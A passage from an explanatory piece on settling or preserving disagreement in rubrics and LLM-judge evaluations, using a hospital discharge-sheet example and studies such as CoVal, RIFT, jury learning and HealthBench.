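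The researchers tested the diagnosis separately. They had GPT-5 write 40 proposed changes to criteria for a mental health chatbot, some with reasons or examples. Two members of the team then independently decided which of the five kinds of disagreement applied to each. The table shows their agreement, along with how well a smaller model, GPT-5.4-mini, matched the labels they settled on after discussion:

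| Kind of disagreement | Alpha between the two people | Alpha between the model and the final labels |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning | 0.48 | 0.225 |
| Goals | 0.41 | 0.263 |
| Mental model | 0.07 | 0.540 |
| Information | 0.05 | 0.605 |
| Taste | −0.09 | 0.280 |

For mental models, information and taste, the two people agreed about as often as chance would predict. The model did worst on meaning and goals, where the people had done best, so the figures don't support Chiang and colleagues' claim that the model and the human coders showed a consistent pattern across the categories. The model's higher scores on information and mental models don't show that it is better than people at identifying those causes. The two coders had refined the definitions and added worked examples while discussing these same 40 cases, and the model was given the refined definitions and the examples.

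The human figures may also make the task look harder than it would be in the hospital. Like kappa, alpha can be low when a category is rare. A language model had also invented the proposals, so nobody could ask the proposer what they meant. Zhang and colleagues agreed more when three of them independently coded 50 new disagreements from each dataset, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58. But many of the causes they coded, such as length and format, were visible in the answers, and it is much harder to tell from the outside whether somebody lacks a fact or has different priorities.

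The hospital should therefore have two people classify the reasons separately and treat each cause as a guess until a test supports it. Suppose a patient writes, "I want the full list because I always lose the leaflet." One person might call this missing information, because the patient doesn't know that the ward can text her a link to the leaflet. The other might call it a difference in goals, because she wants everything in one place. The organiser can test this by telling her about the link and asking whether she still wants the full list.

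## Deciding whether to keep or settle a disagreement in the criteria

The tests narrowed the hospital's dispute but didn't end it. Once everyone knew about the leaflet in the box, 13 of 20 patients and 7 of 20 clinicians still preferred the long sheet. That splits the votes 20 to 20, so neither sheet has even a simple majority. Somebody has to decide whether to include a criterion about side effects.

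### Six ways to write the criterion

| Option | What the rubric would contain |
|---|---|
| One accountable person decides | The chief pharmacist's rule: "Lists only the dangerous side effects and says how to get the full list" |
| Keep only the criteria that most people in both groups accept | Nothing about how many side effects to list |
| Write a conditional criterion | "Lists every known side effect if the patient has asked for the full list, and otherwise only the dangerous ones" |
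| Keep a rubric for each group | For patients: "Lists every known side effect". For clinicians: "Lists only the dangerous side effects" |
| Record the distribution | "Lists every known side effect (65% of patients and 35% of clinicians prefer this)" |
| Have the system ask the user | "Asks the patient which list they want before writing the sheet, and follows the answer" |

If the chief pharmacist decides, the assistant has one clear target and everyone knows whom to ask about it. The decision disadvantages the people who wanted something else. Telling patients where to find the full list might satisfy the eight who want to recognise a minor effect without phoning anyone, but perhaps not the five who said the hospital shouldn't decide what they know about their own treatment.

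Leaving out the disputed criteria is quick and offends nobody at first, but both sheets would then get full marks, because both name the dose and say which symptoms need urgent help. The number of side effects the assistant lists would depend on the underlying model's tendencies rather than on the rubric.

A conditional criterion works when people want different things for themselves. The hospital has to record what each patient asked for and choose a default for patients who haven't said. Choosing the default raises the same disagreement again, but for fewer patients. A judge must also be able to check the condition. "If the patient has asked for the full list" is easy to check, but "if the patient would benefit from the full list" leaves the judge to settle the disagreement.

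Separate rubrics make sense when groups disagree about many criteria or receive different outputs, for example if the assistant also wrote a summary for the family doctor. They suit the discharge sheet less well. Seven of the 20 patients prefer the short sheet, so the patients' rubric would be wrong for about a third of them. The hospital would also have to maintain two rubrics and decide which one to apply when a patient gets only one sheet.

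Recording the distribution keeps the most information and lets the hospital put off the decision. A researcher comparing models may never need to decide. But a nurse has to hand each patient a sheet, and the assistant can't determine from "65% of patients" which one to write.

Having the assistant ask gives the choice to the person it affects most. But asking takes time on a busy day, and some patients will be too ill or too worried to choose. The wording of the question may also steer them. "Would you like to know everything that could go wrong?" will probably lead to fewer requests for the full list than "Would you like the complete information?" A judge has to see the conversation as well as the sheet to score this criterion.

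### The case for settling it

If the hospital's rubric leaves the disagreement open, a labeller or an LLM judge may settle it without reporting it, as the judges did when they picked whichever answer had won on more criteria. If a named person decides instead, that person can explain the choice and change it.

One expert can also work faster than a committee. People revise their criteria as they read outputs, and an expert working alone can read 30 sheets in an afternoon, rewrite a criterion and score them all again, whereas a committee would need another meeting. Speed matters most at the start, when the assistant may still be getting doses wrong and those errors should be fixed before anyone spends three hours on dry coughs. A single author can also make the criteria fit together, while a group may settle on whatever its members object to least, as one product team did with "groundedness".

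If an expert settles the disagreement, the choice of expert may decide the outcome. Experts often disagree with each other, as they did in MultiPref, and they can miss things that matter to the people they serve, as the dietitians did before they saw any outputs. A pharmacist can reasonably write the first version of the hospital's rubric, but that version isn't evidence of what patients want.

People also need a consistent product. A nurse who answers the phone has to know what is on the sheet, and the hospital can check one format more thoroughly than several. But the hospital can be consistent without giving everyone the same sheet, as long as it applies the same rule to everyone. For example, it could give the full list to every patient who asks for it.

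Some criteria shouldn't depend on votes. Suppose 18 of the 20 patients found the line about calling an ambulance frightening and wanted it removed. The hospital should keep it, because a patient who doesn't recognise a swelling tongue as an emergency could die, and clinicians have a duty to disclose severe effects. Every sheet must meet criteria like this, and people's preferences apply only once it does.

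OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, has a similar arrangement. The company sets boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work subject to those constraints (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026).

### How OpenAI handled public disagreement with its rules

OpenAI also compared these rules with the public's views in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where people's values differ. They ranked four answers to each prompt and explained their choices. GPT-5 Thinking, a language model, then ranked the same answers by applying the Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time, although the model had already been trained on data about human preferences, which may have raised the figure.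 The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

A reasoning model and a researcher each turned the largest gaps into proposed changes. The model looked for patterns in the disagreements, proposed new wording and tested whether it brought the rankings closer to people's. The researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, working more slowly but noticing things the model missed, such as that people would want the Spec to cover indirect signs of suicidal intent. Reviewers inside OpenAI then decided what to do with the proposals.

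OwnYourAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), a commercial summary of the study, describes OpenAI's main decisions. OpenAI clarified the Spec's rule on political persuasion, which had allowed "general persuasive political content" and now allows content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, politician or party. The rule still bans exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them. Many participants also wanted to allow political content tailored to particular audiences, but OpenAI rejected this because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. It deferred a third proposal, to allow erotica for consenting adults. A large share of participants supported this proposal and it fitted the company's existing intentions, but OpenAI wanted more research and product work first.

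The rejection is a good example of why someone should be able to overrule a popular view. Participants considered each prompt in isolation, and a single tailored message may look harmless. Nobody could see from one prompt the danger of sending millions of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its study wasn't designed to capture effects of this kind.

The deferral didn't last long. In mid-October, seven weeks after OpenAI published the study, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’* that the company would allow erotic content in ChatGPT. When the hospital defers a decision, it should write down what has to change before it revisits it and who will judge whether that has happened.

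The process also left OpenAI to judge criticism of its own rules. The company was less willing to change rules with more authority in the Spec, and it didn't check the final proposals with participants. It looked for shared preferences and left people's disagreements for later research. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists collective alignment among the kinds of public feedback the company is investing in.

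An organisation can also protect a preference by calling it a safety rule. A clinician might call the one-page limit a safety matter when the real concern is time. Before adding a criterion to the floor, the hospital should name the harm it prevents, the evidence for that harm, and any law or professional duty that applies. The ambulance line easily meets this test, but the page limit would need evidence that patients with longer sheets overlook the urgent symptoms.

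### The case for keeping it

Fazelpour and Fleisher (2025), in *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment*, argue that developers lose knowledge when they remove disagreement. They call excluding or weakening relevant disagreement "perspectival homogenization" and object to it when it is unjustified. A majority vote excludes the minority's labels, while an average reduces their influence. A team can also exclude disagreement before anyone votes by not inviting the people who would have disagreed.

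They regard the harm as both epistemic, because it damages what people can know, and ethical. Software for detecting abusive posts illustrates both. If most annotators don't know how a community speaks, they can outvote those who do. The software may then label African American English as toxic or fail to recognise homophobic abuse. These errors make it less accurate and harm the people whose knowledge could have prevented them.

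Fazelpour and Fleisher give several reasons why disagreement can improve knowledge. People from different backgrounds bring different information, and they explain themselves more fully because they expect others to see things differently. When group members are similar, they tend to overestimate how much they all know and may keep doubts to themselves. Open disagreement also pushes each side to look for evidence and examine the other side's claims. Even when nobody changes their mind, the disagreement gives later users a reason to be less confident in the result.

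Their framework divides the work into three stages. Before a task, a team decides whether disagreement could help and whose views it needs. During the task, the team decides how people will communicate. Afterwards, it decides what to record. They don't think that every minority view merits preservation, and their argument suggests four questions for deciding how much weight to give one:

1. **Is the task complex or uncertain, or does it depend on experience that only some people have?** Disagreement adds little to routine work. But it can matter in tasks that seem objective, such as labelling clinical data, because experts may have good reasons to differ.
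2. **Do the people who disagree have relevant experience?** Belonging to a group isn't enough. Fazelpour and Fleisher draw on standpoint theory, which holds that people gain special insight into an injustice by examining and resisting it together. They therefore advise working with community leaders and advocacy groups, as well as recruiting by demographic category.
3. **How good are their reasons?** Weak evidence or faulty reasoning lowers the weight of a view. It gains weight if people reach it independently from different evidence.
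4. **Would leaving the disagreement out make the result look more certain than it is?** If so, the team should at least report it.

The answers to these questions support the patients' wish for a longer list. Patients know what puzzles them at home, and the ward nurse independently reported calls about a cough that wasn't on the sheet. The answers would give little support to a demand to remove the ambulance warning if the only reason for it were a dislike of frightening words.

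The framework is less help with the five patients who believe that the hospital shouldn't decide what they know. Fazelpour and Fleisher deliberately focus on how disagreement benefits knowledge, and these patients aren't offering evidence about what the sheet does. The best reason to respect their view is ethical. The information is about their own treatment, and giving it to them needn't affect anyone else's sheet.

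The framework also does not rule out settling a dispute. A chief pharmacist who has read the patients' reasons, answered them and published the votes has used the disagreement before deciding. A rubric that a pharmacist writes alone on the first day may be a sensible start, but it is hard to defend as a final version because it doesn't draw on that disagreement.

Fazelpour and Fleisher also criticise studies in which people label outputs alone and the team takes a majority vote, because nobody hears the reasons behind a dissenting label. An evaluator who spots a privacy risk that everyone else missed would look like an outlier. They accept that discussion takes time and causes friction, so they suggest arranging who sees whose views and sharing reasons as well as verdicts. The hospital can still collect private answers first, as long as people discuss the disputed sheets afterwards. Their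 argument is philosophical and based on research about groups. They don't test whether teams that keep disagreements write better rubrics.

### What CoVal kept and what it left out

Researchers at OpenAI have tried both keeping and removing disagreements, using the same data. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published the criteria that participants wrote during the 2025 study. After ranking four answers to a prompt, each participant rated six ready-made criteria from −10 ("avoid this") to +10 ("do this"). They could also write and rate their own. Other participants didn't see these additions, so each one has only its writer's rating.

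Language models first removed comments such as "I like this", along with criteria that were unclear, irrelevant, too subjective or self-contradictory. This left 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. The researchers released these as CoVal-full, which has an average of 15.4 criteria per prompt, including some that conflict. They then made a shorter version, CoVal-core, using language models and human review:

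1. They reworded every criterion so that satisfying it counted in an answer's favour.
2. They merged criteria that meant the same thing and adjusted their ratings.
3. They selected up to four of the highest-rated criteria that were compatible and didn't repeat each other.

About 95% of prompts ended up with four criteria. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the core version often reflects the dominant views among participants.

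The published examples show what this removed. In one prompt, a manager who thinks women are too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants wanted the answer to state a clear moral objection and also to keep a neutral, non-judgemental tone. CoVal-full contains both criteria, but CoVal-core contains neither.

The selection didn't remove every conflict. In another prompt, a parent asks for help talking to a child about "our beliefs on being gay". One core criterion requires a neutral tone without personal opinions, and another requires affirming that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. Many religious parents wouldn't consider that affirmation neutral. In the published scores, GPT-5-Chat satisfies both criteria, although its answer never makes the affirmation outright and leaves blanks for the family's own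 belief. GPT-5-Thinking asked the parent to describe their beliefs and offered both an affirming script and a religious one. This is close to having the system ask the user, but none of the four criteria gave credit for asking.

To score an answer with CoVal-core, the researchers calculated the share of its criteria that the answer satisfied. For CoVal-full, they added up the contributions of the satisfied criteria and divided by the highest total possible:

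contribution of a criterion = average rating × (number of people who rated it)^¼

If two criteria have the same average rating, one rated by 16 people counts twice as much as one rated by a single person, because the fourth root of 16 is 2.

The researchers tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 from the original study and 297 new. For each prompt, people ranked the original answer that the crowd had liked best and two rewrites of it by a language model. One rewrite used criteria from CoVal-full, and the other was meant only to be helpful and clear in general.

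| | CoVal-full | CoVal-core | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of answers in the same order as the crowd's combined ranking | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Individual choices predicted correctly | A little over 60% | A little over 60% | 50% |

Hitzig and colleagues conclude that the core version preserves most of the signal in the full one for these answers. That fairly describes how well the core version predicts the crowd's ranking. But they made that ranking by averaging the positions people gave each answer, which removed the disagreement, so predicting it well doesn't show that nothing was lost.

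Suppose the hospital asks 40 patients and 20 clinicians, and the proportions stay the same as before. The long sheet is preferred by 26 patients and seven clinicians, 33 of the 60 people, so the combined ranking puts it first. A rubric containing only "lists every known side effect" would match that ranking perfectly, even though it omits what the other 27 people wanted and would predict only 55% of individual choices. A rubric that kept both sides' criteria could not match the ranking any better, so scoring rubrics by that match gives no credit for including the minority's criteria.

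The scoring formula also hides conflict in CoVal-full, even though the data preserve it. If eight patients rate a criterion +9 and eight clinicians rate it −9, the average is 0 and the criterion contributes nothing to the score. A criterion that all 16 people mildly want, at +3, contributes 6.

The choice of answers may have mattered too. All three came from the crowd's favourite, so none was written from the point of view of people who disliked it. For the four original answers, which researchers generated to represent different viewpoints, the match with the crowd was lower, at 0.61 for the full version and 0.58 for the core, but the two sets of answers differ too much to compare directly.

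For disputed prompts, Hitzig and colleagues recommend reporting results for different groups or weightings instead of one definitive ranking. A fairer test of what the core version loses would compare how well each version predicts the choices of people who disagree with the majority.

### Why compromise wording fails

A team that doesn't want to choose may look for wording that everyone can accept. *RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) describes eight common faults in rubrics that help explain why this goes wrong. Three experts examined 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by software, and revised their list of faults until they found no new ones. Annotators then applied the list independently and agreed on 87% of judgements, with an average kappa of 0.64.

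Each fault could appear in a compromise over the discharge sheet:

| Compromise | Fault | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Covers side effects appropriately" | Subjective | Each judge decides what is appropriate |
| "Is complete, brief and reassuring" | Non-atomic | One mark covers three qualities, and the long sheet has only some of them |
| "Lists all the significant side effects" | Ungrounded | Nobody has written down which effects are significant |
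| "Is one and a half pages long" | Misaligned or rigid | It splits the difference at a length nobody asked for |
| No criterion about side effects | Missing criteria | A sheet can leave them out without losing marks |
| "Names at least eight side effects" | Hackable | Eight trivial effects would earn full marks |
| "Mentions side effects" | Low signal | Both sheets pass |
| "Lists every side effect" and "Leaves out no side effect" | Redundant criteria | The patients' wish counts twice |

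In CoVal, for example, some participants wanted an answer about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal to point out patriarchal power and the drawbacks for women. Others wanted it to stick to economics and avoid moral or religious commentary. The core criterion on this point is "Mention how polygyny affects gender equality." An answer could meet it by describing only benefits for women or only harms, so the criterion doesn't favour either side's idea of a good answer.

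The eight faults do not include contradiction, although the detailed instructions for RIFT still refer to a "Self-Contradictory" label. A team could therefore check a rubric against the list and miss two criteria that contradict each other. The hospital should check for contradictions separately.

A language model may be more likely than a person to draft a vague compromise. Qi and colleagues found subjective wording in 86.7% of software-written rubrics and 52.6% of human-written ones. Misaligned or overly rigid criteria were more common in the human-written rubrics, appearing in 63.2% of them and 20.0% of the software-written ones. These percentages are consistent with samples of only 30 software-written and 19 human-written rubrics, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

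Models aren't reliable at catching the faults either. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 their definitions and scored it with F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of faults it found with the share of its warnings that were right. It scored 0.86 for subjective wording, but calling every rubric subjective would score about 0.85 at the rates above. It scored 0 for hackable rubrics. A simpler check is to have a few patients and clinicians apply the proposed wording to the long and short sheets. If both sheets pass, or people disagree about which one does, the compromise hasn't settled the original disagreement.

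### A rule for choosing

The following order rests on reasoning, since none of these studies compared all six options:

1. If a law, a professional duty or good evidence of serious harm determines the answer, put the criterion in the floor and don't offer a choice.
2. If nobody needs a decision yet, record how many people in each group hold each view.
3. If people can receive different outputs without harming anyone else, write a conditional criterion. Have the system ask when it doesn't know what the person wants. Use separate rubrics if the groups differ on most criteria or receive different kinds of output.
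4. If everyone has to receive the same output, have an accountable person decide after reading the reasons on each side.

Keeping only the widely accepted criteria is useful while a team works through these steps, as long as the team notes in the rubric what is missing. It shouldn't be the team's final way of settling a dispute that affects what people receive.

The hospital's minimum requirements cover the dose and the urgent symptoms. The ward must still decide how to handle the other side effects. A conditional criterion fits because giving one patient a longer list doesn't harm anyone else. If the full list leads some patients to stop taking their blood-pressure tablets, the risk falls mainly on the patients who asked for the list. Tuberculosis would be a harder case, because a patient who stops treatment can infect other people.

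The chief pharmacist still has to choose what patients get if they don't answer the question. OpenAI describes a model's defaults as "powerful", and many patients will probably keep whatever the hospital gives them. A reasonable argument for the short list is that patients can ask for more later but can't easily forget a frightening list. However, they may not know what is missing, so the short list should include instructions for getting the rest.

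### A record of dissent

Whoever decides should write down what people disagreed about. Otherwise, a developer who inherits the rubric will see a short list of side effects and assume that everybody wanted it. The record can be brief:

| What to record | Invented example |
|---|---|
| The disputed point | Which side effects to list when the patient hasn't chosen |
| The current criterion | "Lists only the dangerous side effects and says how to get the full list" |
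| Who decided, and when | The chief pharmacist, 3 March |
| Each group's views | 18 of 20 patients and 4 of 20 clinicians first chose the long sheet; 13 and 7 chose it after learning about the leaflet |
| The best reason for the decision | "Patients can ask for more, but they can't easily forget a frightening list." |
| The best reason against it | "It isn't for the hospital to decide what I know about my own treatment." |
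| What would reopen the question | More than one patient in ten phones about an effect that isn't on the sheet |
| Next review | 3 September |

Fazelpour and Fleisher recommend documenting the decisions from all three stages together. A vote of 13 to 7 means little to a reader who doesn't know how the hospital recruited the patients or whether they heard the clinicians' reasons before voting. The hospital should include in the record its recruitment method, the order of the tests and the individual verdicts, with codes in place of names. Before filing the record, the organiser should ask someone who opposed the decision to check that the recorded reason against it is the one they would give.

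## What each choice does to evaluation scores

The hospital now has a rubric and a record of who objected to it. An LLM judge will apply the rubric to thousands of sheets, so the hospital needs to check how often the judge's verdicts match people's. That rate depends heavily on how the hospital handles disagreement among people when calculating it.

### What a single verdict hides

Suppose that a large group of raters agrees on half the sheets and splits 60 to 40 on the other half. The judge either accepts or rejects each sheet. The best it can do is give the majority's verdict every time, and its agreement with individual raters is then:

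agreement = 0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 60% = 80%

Two raters picked at random agree less often than that. On a split sheet, they give the same verdict 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, so their overall agreement is 76%.

| What the hospital compares | Agreement |
|---|---|
| The best possible judge with the majority verdict | 100% |
| The best possible judge with individual raters | 80% |
| One rater with another | 76% |

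If the hospital publishes only the first figure, readers won't know that one in five ratings differed from the judge's. A judge can score higher than the third figure, though readers may mistake that figure for a limit. A judge that scored 78% against individual raters would do better than a typical rater and still have room to improve. James cites Richie and colleagues, who warn against treating agreement between annotators as a hard ceiling.

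Now suppose that patients supply four-fifths of the ratings and clinicians the rest. Judge A agrees with 90% of the patients' verdicts and 50% of the clinicians':

overall agreement = 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%

Tossing a coin would match half the clinicians' verdicts, so judge A is useless for predicting what they think. The overall figure conceals this, and it can also change which judge looks better:

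| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with patients | 90% | 75% |
| Agreement with clinicians | 50% | 75% |
| All ratings pooled | 82% | 75% |
| Both groups weighted equally | 70% | 75% |

A developer could even raise the pooled score while making judge A worse for clinicians. If the judge's agreement rose to 95% with patients and fell to 35% with clinicians, the pooled figure would be 83%. The hospital should therefore publish each group's score and number of raters.

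### How low the ceiling can be

Some disagreement is noise, so comparing a model with every individual label makes the highest achievable score look too low. In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) tried to remove this noise so they could compare a model's decision with each person's "primary label", the one that person would give most often if asked repeatedly.

Their main example is a dataset of online comments that people had labelled as toxic or not, in which some people had labelled the same comment twice. Where 55% to 60% of labels agreed, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time. If p is the chance that any one answer differs from the person's primary label, two answers conflict when exactly one of them does:

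2 × p × (1 − p) = 0.291, so p = 0.176

Suppose that six people out of ten call a comment toxic. If s is the share whose primary label is "toxic", then:

0.6 = s × 0.824 + (1 − s) × 0.176, so s is about 0.65

Removing the noise moves the split from 60–40 to about 65–35, which is still a long way from agreement. The researchers then calculated how an imaginary model would do if it always gave the most popular label. By the usual method it would score 100% on every task:

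| Task | Best accuracy after the adjustment |
|---|---|
| Choosing which meaning of a word a sentence uses | 99.7% |
| Naming the object in a small photograph | 91.1% |
| Rating adult content on web pages | 79.5% |
| Judging whether an article is credible | 62.6% |

The measure for toxic comments was ROC AUC, the chance that a model ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A real model of the time scored 0.973 against the combined labels and 0.726 after the adjustment. The imaginary model, which matched the majority perfectly, scored 0.734 after the same adjustment, so a perfect match would have satisfied hardly any more people.

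When the researchers checked the correction on 577 comments that at least one person had labelled three or more times, it moved the imaginary model's accuracy only about 27% of the way towards the figure calculated from people's usual answers.

### Scoring the split instead of the verdict

A judge can also predict how people will divide. The hospital would then compare the prediction with a soft label, the actual share of people who accepted each sheet. A simple measure is the Manhattan distance, which adds the error in the share who accept to the error in the share who reject. With two possible verdicts, that comes to:

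distance = 2 × |actual share who accept − predicted share who accept|

If 65% of patients accept the long sheet, a prediction of 60% has a Manhattan distance of 0.10 and a prediction of 100% has a distance of 0.70. For ratings on a scale, the Wasserstein distance also depends on how far apart the ratings are. If everyone gives a sheet 4 out of 5, the Wasserstein distance is 1 for a prediction that everyone will give it 5, and 3 for a prediction that everyone will give it 1. The Manhattan distance is 2 in both cases.

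An average distance can still mislead. In the earlier example, suppose the majority accepts every sheet. A judge that always predicts 100% acceptance has a distance of 0 on the unanimous sheets and 0.8 on the split ones. A judge that always predicts 80% has a distance of 0.4 on both. Both average 0.4, and neither judge's predictions show which sheets people disagree about. The hospital should report unanimous and split sheets separately.

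Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, report on the third Learning with Disagreements competition. Fifteen teams predicted either the split on each item or the label that each named person had given. The second task shows how well a system can represent individuals:

| Task | People who labelled the data | Error of the best system | Error from always predicting the commonest label |
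|---|---|---|---|
| Irony in social media replies | 506 | 28.9% | 31.6% |
| Sarcasm, on a six-point scale | 872 | 15.6% | 23.9% |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 4 | 12.4% | 34.5% |
| Whether two questions mean the same, from −5 to 5 | 4 | 8.0% | 36.2% |

For the two scales, the error is how far off the predictions were on average, as a share of the scale's length. The systems did much better on the last two tasks, where they had many labels from each of only four people. Those people had also written explanations, which the best systems used. The three leading teams all calculated the split from their predictions for individuals.

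For systems built on large language models, a person's earlier labels improved predictions much more than their age, gender or other background did. Some smaller models did benefit from knowing people's nationality and ethnicity. But everyone in the test data also appeared in the training data, so the competition did not test predictions for people with no earlier labels, such as a patient who has just arrived on the ward.

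Gordon and colleagues raise a more basic objection to soft labels. Even if a model predicts the split perfectly, somebody must still decide whether to remove a comment, and either choice will displease part of the group. The hospital faces this problem whenever every patient has to receive the same sheet.

### Choosing a jury

Jury learning makes the choice of whose views count explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, let a developer decide how many seats on an imaginary jury go to people with particular characteristics. The system works in four steps:

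1. It learns to predict how each person in the dataset would label a new item.
2. It fills the seats by drawing people at random from the groups the developer chose.
3. It predicts each juror's decision and averages them.
4. It repeats the draw many times and takes the median of the averages.

Suppose the hospital wants a jury of 12 to choose between the long and short sheets. As before, 65% of patients and 35% of clinicians prefer the long one:

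| Patients | Clinicians | Expected votes for the long sheet |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 5.2 + 1.4 = 6.6 |
| 6 | 6 | 3.9 + 2.1 = 6.0 |
| 4 | 8 | 2.6 + 2.8 = 5.4 |

The long sheet wins with eight patients, ties with six and loses with four. In pooled ratings, the balance between groups may depend on who happened to be recruited. With a jury, somebody has to choose how many members come from each group and can be asked to defend that choice.

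But the votes are predictions, and the best system in the irony task was wrong about individuals 29% of the time. Before relying on a predicted jury, the hospital should compare the jury's predicted votes with those of real patients and clinicians on sheets that weren't in the system's training data.

### Whether LLM judges can represent minority views

A language model that gives balanced answers may not be balanced as a judge. *Arbiters of Ambivalence* (Radharapu, Revel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on questions that divide people, such as whether live music is more enjoyable than recorded music. The questions came from ten datasets covering topics such as moral dilemmas, cultural norms and controversial issues.

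Each model first answered the questions itself and could say that a matter was debatable. It then judged two short texts arguing for opposite sides and could call a tie. On controversial questions, the share of neutral responses was 79 to 96 percentage points lower when the models judged the two texts together than when they answered the questions themselves, and 46 to 68 points lower when they scored each text separately from 0 to 10. On questions with known human answers, the judges that took sides most consistently were also the furthest from the human split.

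In one experiment, models debated each question, and a judge model then picked a winner or called a tie. The share of ties depended mostly on which model was judging. Claude 3.5 Haiku called a tie in 8% to 11% of debates and Llama 3.1 8B in 62% to 65%, regardless of which model debated. A team that changes its judge may therefore see its scores change even if the outputs stay the same.

These results don't prove that the judges suppressed minority views. One text may have been better written, and the researchers noticed that judges paid attention to reasoning and presentation. A tie also represents a 70–30 split poorly. The five models were Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, two Llama 3.1 models and Mistral 7B. Newer models have since replaced all of them.

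Bazaid and Zubiaga tested a newer model, GPT-5.6 Terra, on their Arabic comments. It did better when they asked how many of the three annotators would call a comment sexist than when they asked for a single verdict. Across the three dialects, the average Manhattan distance fell from 0.467 to 0.398, and agreement with the majority label also improved slightly.

But it was poor at telling which comments people disagreed about. Given one contested and one unanimous comment, it ranked the contested one as more divisive only 54% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A simple program using only the words in the comments scored 59% to 60%.

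The model's labels also matched some annotators' labels more often than others'. On the Moroccan comments, they matched two annotators' labels 83% to 85% of the time and the third's 73% of the time. The first two annotators each called just over half of the comments sexist, while the third called 35% sexist. Showing the model examples of each annotator's labels reduced its error rate for the Saudi and Egyptian groups but raised it from 20.6% to 23.7% for the Moroccan group.

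Bazaid and Zubiaga examined 89 comments that GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly called sexist but that two smaller models, trained on the annotators' labels, classified correctly. Of these, 35 gave religious or modesty advice, and all three annotators had labelled 23 of the 35 as not sexist. The researchers can't tell whether this reflects a bias towards religious content or a different reading of gender norms. The pattern didn't show up in the overall scores, which were close: 0.799 for GPT-5.6 Terra and 0.771 for the better of the smaller models, even though the smaller models tended to make the opposite mistake and miss subtle sexism.

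The hospital should have its judge predict what share of each group would accept a sheet, then check the predictions against real verdicts. The check should include sheets that patients and clinicians disagree about, since a judge can do well on average by getting the easy ones right.

### What a score means when experts disagree

Physicians split on 22.5% of the HealthBench cases that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, and 94.1% of the cases had exactly two physicians. When two physicians split, a grader agrees with one and disagrees with the other, whatever it decides. If every case had two, the most any grader could agree with individual physicians would be:

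maximum agreement = 77.5% + 22.5% ÷ 2 = about 89%

The ceiling also varies by topic. Physicians split on 30.0% of the cases about seeking more context and 19.2% of those about expressing uncertainty, which gives ceilings of 85% and about 90%. A grader that scored 84% on both would be close to the ceiling on the first but have more room to improve on the second.

HealthBench reported a macro-F1 of 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the model that graded answers. Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "met" and "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the more common one. Borgohain and Mariathas argue that this figure mainly reflects disagreement among physicians, not a weakness in the model. Physicians scored between 0.57 and 0.73 against each other, depending on the topic, so GPT-4.1 did about as well as a physician.

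A grader could score higher than 0.709. Physicians chose "met" 77% of the time. If a grader gave the physicians' shared verdict whenever they agreed and "not met" whenever they split, its macro-F1 on the pooled data would be roughly 0.86. As in the first example, the best possible grader would match experts better than one expert matches another.

*HealthBench Professional*, OpenAI's successor to *HealthBench*, uses tasks that clinicians bring to ChatGPT in their work. Three or more physicians write each rubric and revise it over three phases of adjudication. This should remove careless errors and unclear wording, but it can also remove real disagreements between the physicians. A reader would need the physicians' views from before the adjudication to tell a criterion that everyone wanted from one that two physicians talked a third into accepting.

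A judge's score can look better when compared with human performance than with a perfect score. Suppose the hospital shows a judge 100 pairs of sheets and asks which sheet in each pair is better. The judge matches the choices of a panel of experts 60% of the time, while other experts match them 75% of the time. Guessing would match them 50% of the time, so the judge has covered 40% of the distance from guessing to human performance, but only 20% of the distance from guessing to a perfect score.

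With 100 pairs, the margin of error around the judge's 60% score is about ten points. The gap between the judge and the other experts is larger than that, but the judge's score is barely distinguishable from guessing. If a second judge scored 52%, chance could explain the difference. A judge that scored 75% would match the panel about as well as people do, and a higher score might mean only that it had learned these particular experts' tastes.

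### What to disclose

Chehbouni and colleagues propose that anyone using an LLM judge fill in five cards with 45 questions. The cards cover the context, the criteria, the trial stage, the final set-up and the evaluation of the judge itself. Several of the questions would expose a hidden disagreement:

- Did the test include hard cases, such as items that divided the annotators?
- Did the team change the criteria after trying out the judge?
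- How did it calculate the final score, and why did it report the results that way?
- Does it present results that it hasn't combined into one figure?
- What harm could follow if the results are wrong?

To answer the third question, the hospital would have to explain why it had pooled four patients' ratings with every clinician's. None of the 45 questions covers the highest score that the raters' disagreement allows, so the hospital should add that. James also recommends describing how raters were assigned to items, how many ratings are missing and how common each verdict is.

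The hospital could report its main results in a short table. In this invented example, 20 patients and 20 clinicians have judged the same 25 sheets:

| | Judge's agreement with individual verdicts | Best possible with one verdict per sheet |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 78% | 86% |
| Clinicians | 62% | 83% |
| Both, weighted equally | 70% | 74% |

The judge is 21 points below the score it could achieve for clinicians (second row), although it is only four points below the best possible score in the last row. If the hospital uses a single verdict for both groups, it can close little of the clinician gap without losing agreement with patients. Separate predictions for each group could close more of it.

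### What it costs to keep the disagreement

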